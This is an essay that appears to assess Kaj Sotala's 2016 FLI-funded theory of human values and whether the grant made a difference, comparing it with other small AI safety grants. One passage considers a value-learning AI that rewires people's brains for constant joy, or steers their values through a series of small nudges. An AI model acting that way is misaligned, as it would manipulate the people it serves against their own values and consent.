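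For morality, Sotala relied on the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who holds that moral judgments mostly begin as quick feelings and the reasoning comes afterwards. Haidt's best-known example is an adult brother and sister who sleep together once, use two kinds of contraception, keep it secret and feel closer as a result. Most people immediately say this was wrong. When they mention birth defects, the interviewer reminds them of the contraception, and they look for another reason. Sotala attributes this reaction to the strong negative feeling that the concept of incest already carries.

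Culture can also attach such feelings to concepts. At a temple in Orissa, India, foreigners and dogs may approach the entrance, bathed worshippers may enter the courtyard, and only the priest may enter the inner sanctum. A child who grows up with these rules has to form concepts that connect purity with the right behaviour, and may later find abstract ideas of sacredness obvious.

### An AI that maps what people care about

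Sotala's value learner would work in four steps. Imagine that it is helping an elderly man decide whether to move into a care home.

1. It finds out what is rewarding for him, such as food, company or independence. Researchers would not need a complete list in advance, because the AI could discover the sources of reward for each person.
2. It maps his concepts and the feelings attached to them. "My own kitchen" may be strongly positive and "being a burden" strongly negative.
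3. It uses the map to rank the options. If he has no clear view of life in a care home, it simulates how much reward he would get there and estimates how he would come to feel about it.
4. It judges its own plans in the same way, and drops any that his values would reject.

The man's feelings may well contradict each other. Haidt describes people who think abortion is wrong when they consider the fetus and right when they consider the woman, and who go back and forth until one side feels right. Sotala thought an AI could predict where this process would end. It could also suggest cases the person had not considered, since it can take far more intuitions into account at once.

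The fourth step is the main safeguard. Sotala told Creighton about an AI that learns that people want to be happy and wires their brains for constant joy. The simulation in the third step might well rate this highly, because a person wired that way would receive enormous reward. In the paper, Sotala replies that the AI must first check whether rewriting the person's brain is acceptable under the person's values. The rule is sensible, but the AI uses its own map of the person to make that check, so a mistake in the map can also disable the safeguard.

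A strong feeling also doesn't always deserve to count. Many people have felt disgust at marriages between people of different races, and by Sotala's definition that disgust marks a value just as love of one's children does. The paper's best answer is that an AI could help people grow morally by showing them cases they overlook. In *[Valence series] 2. Valence & Normativity* (2023), Byrnes distinguishes more sharply between what people feel and what should count. He says that a good feeling about a broad concept like "religion" is only a learned rule of thumb, and that people can meaningfully judge only a particular plan or a possible future. Sotala told Creighton that he doubted there was any fact about which values are correct, and that people should look for an arrangement that as many as possible could accept.

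Sotala was also open to AI steering people's values. A feeling that is overruled once may be weaker the next time, so the order in which a person considers moral problems can change where they end up. If there is no single correct end point, an AI might nudge people towards the values that are easiest to satisfy, and many AI systems might together guide the world towards values that most people could share. The AI could nudge someone only in directions the person would endorse, given their existing values, and it would have to respect the wishes of people who would rather settle their moral conflicts without help.

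Still, a person who has learned to want less is easier to satisfy, and a long series of small nudges, each acceptable at the time, could lead to an outcome the person would have refused at the start. Checking every nudge against the person's original values would prevent this, but it would also keep those values from changing. Sotala wanted to avoid that as well, and he does not choose between the two risks.

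### Eight criteria and a rival theory

Sotala added an evaluation of the theory after an anonymous reviewer pointed out that the paper had none. He applied eight criteria to both his theory and the closest alternative he knew of, a 2015 proposal by Can Eren Sezener.

| Criterion | Sotala on his own theory | Sotala on Sezener's |
|---|---|---|
| Psychologically realistic | Based on psychology, with gaps | Some versions would be |
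| Allows for individual differences | Yes | Yes, a vast range |
| Testable | Too vague for new predictions | Too general for new predictions |
| Fits existing theories | Moderately | Not yet |
| Covers every kind of value | Any concept can be a value | In principle, but the right one may be hard to find |
| Handles inner conflict | Partly | Apparently not |
| Handles changing values | Yes | In principle |
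| Extends values to new situations | Possibly, by simulating the person | No obvious way |

Sezener treats a person as two unknown programs, one that produces rewards and one that chooses actions to collect them. The AI looks for pairs of programs that would reproduce everything it has seen the person do, and gives shorter pairs a higher probability. In the usual version of this rule, each extra bit halves the probability, so a pair that is 10 bits shorter starts out 1,024 times as likely. No computer can carry out the full calculation, though an approximation may be possible.

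In the example with the meal, Sezener would look for a person's values in the rule that gives 10, and Sotala in the concept worth 9. Turchin and Denkenberger, in *Literature Review*, a survey of what AI safety researchers had written about human values up to early 2019, object that Sezener equates values with reward and relies on behaviour alone. They also describe a result by Stuart Armstrong that makes relying on behaviour alone a serious problem. Someone who keeps losing at chess may want to win and play badly, or want to lose and play well, and the moves alone don't show which. Under Sotala's theory, the AI would at least look at the player's feelings. Researchers still use behaviour to learn values, as the title of *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows.

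The verdict on testability is the most damaging. Sotala wrote that follow-up work would make the theory specific enough for new predictions. His November 2015 draft also included a "functional" criterion, which required a theory to be precise enough for researchers to build simulated agents with similar values and see whether they behaved as expected. The paper's eight criteria do not include it.

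Sotala also admitted that his theory would not have predicted that less emotional people make more utilitarian judgments, such as sacrificing one person to save several. Joshua Greene's theory, in which slower reasoning competes with emotion, correctly predicts this. Sotala could perhaps reply that these people's horror of killing has faded more than their wish to save lives, but his theory would then need to explain why one feeling fades before the other.

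Sotala could describe an addict's wish to quit as a bad feeling about being a drug user, but could not fully explain why the addict still takes the drug. Byrnes suggests that what a person does depends partly on which thought comes to mind. A smoker who thinks of the taste of a cigarette finds the thought appealing and lights up, but may think instead about being a smoker, which is unpleasant enough to overcome the urge.

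The simulation may not be the best tool for new situations. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) argues that an AI can infer some of a person's values from their other values, because human values have a rational structure. An AI that knew why landowners cared about the air above their land, perhaps because they wanted quiet or room to build, could have predicted that most would tolerate aeroplanes high overhead.

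### Later responses

Little discussion of the paper has been published. Turchin and Denkenberger summarise the definition and the criteria without judging them. They conclude that the theories they survey, by 22 authors, are not very compatible with one another, though several are consistent and well supported.

Later work by others closely resembles Sotala's theory, but this is not evidence that he influenced it. In shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner developed in 2022, past rewards also build up values, which consist of many small influences on decisions, each active in particular contexts. Byrnes also traces the feelings attached to concepts to inborn drives.

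*AI Safety and Reproducibility* (Sarma, Hay and Safron, 2017) cites Sotala in passing, where it notes that neuroscience and psychology can inform the design of AI in many ways. Sarma and Hay had earlier proposed that an AI should start from a rough model of the values that all mammals share, and then learn what human thought and culture have added. In the 2017 article, Sarma, Hay and Safron call for researchers to repeat the key experiments behind any such theory before engineers rely on it, and suggest starting with emotion. Some scientists hold that evolution built in the basic emotions, while others, such as Lisa Feldman Barrett, think that people mostly construct them through social learning. If Barrett is right, the part of Sotala's theory in which evolution decides which emotions are rewarding would need the most revision.

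## What the project delivered and what the money changed

The grant's only known product is the theory that values are concepts charged with feeling. Sotala acknowledged FLI's support at the end of the 2016 paper and gave the grant number, 2015-144120. No other publication with that number has turned up. The paper contains the literature review and the hypothesis about reinforcement learning that he had promised, but none of the promised experiments.

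### What he promised and what he published

The literature review takes up most of the paper. Sotala cites about 50 works in eleven pages, ranging from reinforcement learning and moral psychology to a book on American copyright law. He admitted that he had not yet considered the neuroscience in depth and had not touched sociology at all. The proposal promised to review "the relevant fields" without naming them, so it's hard to say whether these gaps break the promise.

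Sotala delivered about half of the proposed work on reinforcement learning. The proposal was to investigate *the extent* to which it affects people's concepts and values. The paper explains how rewards could shape a concept but doesn't estimate how much they do so compared with, for example, imitation or curiosity. One way to find out would be to train two artificial agents in the same surroundings with different rewards and compare the concepts they form.

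Sotala's strongest example of deep learning was DeepMind's experiment with Atari games, but representing a screen from *Space Invaders* is very different from representing a moral concept. There is no sign that he trained his own network. Fifteen months after the award, *AI Researcher Kaj Sotala* (Kumar, 2016) repeated the two project summaries on FLI's website and listed no results.

Sotala's publication list has nothing on concept learning or value learning after the 2016 paper, although he had promised follow-up work that would make the theory testable. The later entries are about how quickly superintelligence could arrive, how AI could cause a catastrophe, and the long-term future of civilisation. One of these papers may also have drawn on the grant, since the list doesn't name funders.

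An experiment that failed, or that he never wrote up, would not appear on such a list. Open Philanthropy later read a few grantees' first-year reports, but no report from Sotala has turned up. The best evidence is his own recollection years later. He wrote that he had put some effort into the idea that good learners arrive at the same concepts, but "wasn't sure of how exactly to test it". He said the 2016 paper was the farthest he got with his general approach.

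### How visible the paper was

MIRI announced the paper soon after the workshop, but the Future of Life Institute (FLI) seems to have overlooked it. FLI's page for the grant round lists a selection of 43 publications that doesn't include Sotala's. It does include two other papers from the same workshop, one by Jessica Taylor on AI systems that don't push a goal to extremes and one by Roman Yampolskiy on the ways an AI could become dangerous. The annotated list in FLI's *2016 Annual Report* (2017) also omits Sotala, and the report's description of grantees' work on human values mentions Russell, Evans, Christiano and Francesca Rossi.

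The omission is weak evidence about the paper's quality, because the annotated list names only 18 of the 37 recipients. The list on the web page was also compiled a bit carelessly, since it includes a technical report from 2013, two years before FLI awarded any money. FLI also says the round produced 43 peer-reviewed papers, and Open Philanthropy repeats the figure. If FLI got that number by counting the list, it missed at least one paper, because Sotala classes his as peer-reviewed.

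FLI featured the paper in August 2019, three and a half years after the workshop, when Creighton interviewed Sotala for its website. Sotala illustrated the problem with the example of a driver who will pay five dollars to save five minutes but won't pay ten. A navigation system could learn this rule and still wrongly apply it when the driver is having a heart attack. Creighton did not mention that FLI had helped pay for the paper.

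By then, other people's networks were providing the kind of evidence Sotala had once hoped to produce. He pointed to GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released that year, which could write something like a school essay on the American Civil War or continue a battle scene from *The Lord of the Rings*. He said nobody had tried to make it learn as people do, yet its representation was "pretty similar to how humans understand the world".

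Sotala refers readers to Google Scholar for citation counts, but no reliable figure for this paper has turned up.

### Where he went next

By September 2016, Sotala was a researcher at the Foundational Research Institute (FRI) in Berlin. His main subject there was suffering risks, which *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) describes as outcomes that would cause severe suffering on an astronomical scale. He also discussed them in a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *Astronomical Future Suffering and Superintelligence with Kaj Sotala*.

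Sotala returned to human values in a series of LessWrong posts that treat a person as several agents. Creighton calls this a different approach, but it addresses the case of the addict who wants to quit, which the 2016 paper had left unresolved. Sotala thought a better theory would need separate parts of the mind, some pursuing short-term reward and others long-term, with the short-term parts sometimes winning. He later hoped his work on how the mind is organised would also help show which concepts come naturally to people.

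The posts continue the thinking in the paper, but nothing connects them to FLI's money, and Creighton still described Sotala as an FRI researcher in 2019. The grant may have helped him get that position, which he had little more than a year after winning, though there is no evidence that FRI took it into account. FLI's competition was well known, and FLI considered "the part a grant may play in career development" when judging proposals.

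### Would he have written it anyway?

In its call for proposals, FLI said it wanted to pay for research that would otherwise "go unperformed due to lack of available resources". Sotala's paper may not have been such a case. He had already written one paper on concept learning without FLI's help, and he was interested in what human values are before he applied.

Sotala had been tempted by quite different work, and even with an interest in the question, he needed funding for the months it takes to read the literature. Without the grant, he might have written a blog post on the subject, or the same paper two years later.

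Sotala may not have had the money when he wrote the paper. Payment was due on 1 September 2015. By November, he had a preliminary model of human values and was asking readers for comments on his criteria, and he presented the finished paper in February 2016. But FLI's annual report for 2016 describes most of that year's payments to the 37 teams as first instalments. If Sotala's payment was also late, he wrote most of the paper before it arrived. The promised money could still have made a difference, because someone who knows that money is coming can turn down other work.

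Open Philanthropy assessed what the whole grant round had changed a year and a half after the projects began. Its staff thought four projects were particularly likely to help the field grow, and nine others were promising and unlikely to have happened without the competition. They were less impressed by six policy and strategy grants, and thought some of those projects might have gone ahead anyway. Another eight grants went to people or organisations in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. Staff thought these recipients would have been "somewhat likely" to pursue similar projects without the money.

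Sotala was close to MIRI and wrote on LessWrong, both of which have strong ties to effective altruism, so he may well be one of the eight. But Open Philanthropy left most projects unnamed to protect reputations, and nothing else in its review identifies him. Its judgments are also rough, because its staff had not evaluated the projects in depth. It relied most on the impressions of two people, one of whom was Daniel Dewey, who had helped FLI run the competition and also commented on the criteria in Sotala's paper.

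Even if Open Philanthropy did have Sotala in mind, "somewhat likely" covers a wide range, and the cost of what FLI got depends heavily on where in the range he was. If *p* is the probability that he would have written the paper anyway, then

cost per additional paper = $20,000 / (1 − p)

If the paper had a 50% chance of being written without the grant, FLI paid the equivalent of $40,000 for a paper that would not otherwise exist. At 80%, the figure is $100,000. This calculation leaves out the possibility that the money made the paper better or made it appear sooner, and nobody has tried to estimate the chance that it would have been written anyway.

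Open Philanthropy was surprised at how cheap many of the projects were, with average budgets of around $60,000 a year, which it considered less than the cost of one graduate student. At that rate, $20,000 pays for four months of work, or a little under three and a half if Theiss took the largest fee that FLI allowed. That is a reasonable amount of time to read 50 works and write a theoretical paper, but very little to also choose a set of moral concepts, find data on them and train networks.

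### How other small grants turned out

Most of the other FLI grants were too large to be good comparisons. The Long-Term Future Fund, an effective altruism fund, has made many grants closer in size. Sempere's *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021) looked into 23 of them, averaging about $35,000, at least two years after the fund had approved them. They came from two rounds, mostly the second, in which the fund gave $875,150 to 21 recipients (Long-Term Future Fund, *April 2019*, 2019).

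Sempere searched Google, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum for each recipient and compared the results with what one could have expected from the grant.

| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped for | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

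Eleven of the 23 grants, or 48%, did at least as well as expected. If the six grants with very little information all succeeded too, the figure would be 74%. Sempere puts the success rate at 30 to 40%, below the table's 48% by number of grants but close to its 41% by money. The sample excludes five other grants, worth $195,000, because of possible conflicts of interest.

These are one person's quick judgments, and Sempere published the reasoning for only two of them, to spare the other recipients. Sempere also found that some people who seemed to have produced nothing had done work that was unpublished or hard to find. The same could be true of Sotala's experiments, although his own account makes it less likely.

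A grant can also succeed without having changed much. One of Sempere's two published examples is Robert Miles, who received $39,000 to make videos about AI safety. His videos had been getting about 20,000 views each, and the nine he made after the grant averaged 107,000. But Miles was already making videos and received about $12,000 a year from supporters, so the fund can't take all the credit. The other example is a community centre in Moscow that received $50,000. Its organiser told Sempere that the grant had kept it open until 2020, when it began to cover its own costs. He had an obvious reason to speak well of the grant, but he did say what would have happened without it. Sotala doesn't seem to have done the same for his.

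Sempere also noticed that people who had already done the kind of work they applied to do seemed to do significantly better. Sotala's project fits this pattern. Before the award, he had written several theoretical papers on AI but had never published a deep-learning experiment. He then wrote another theoretical paper and still didn't publish an experiment of that kind.

Open Philanthropy's figures look somewhat better. It read the first-year reports of about eight projects that had been below FLI's funding cutoff before Open Philanthropy contributed, and judged that six had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. However, the recipients wrote those reports themselves, while many were still waiting for later instalments.

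Neither Sempere nor Open Philanthropy checked what happened to the rejected applicants. FLI turned down more than 250 proposals in 2015, and if many of those applicants did the work anyway, that would be good reason to think Sotala would have done his without the grant.
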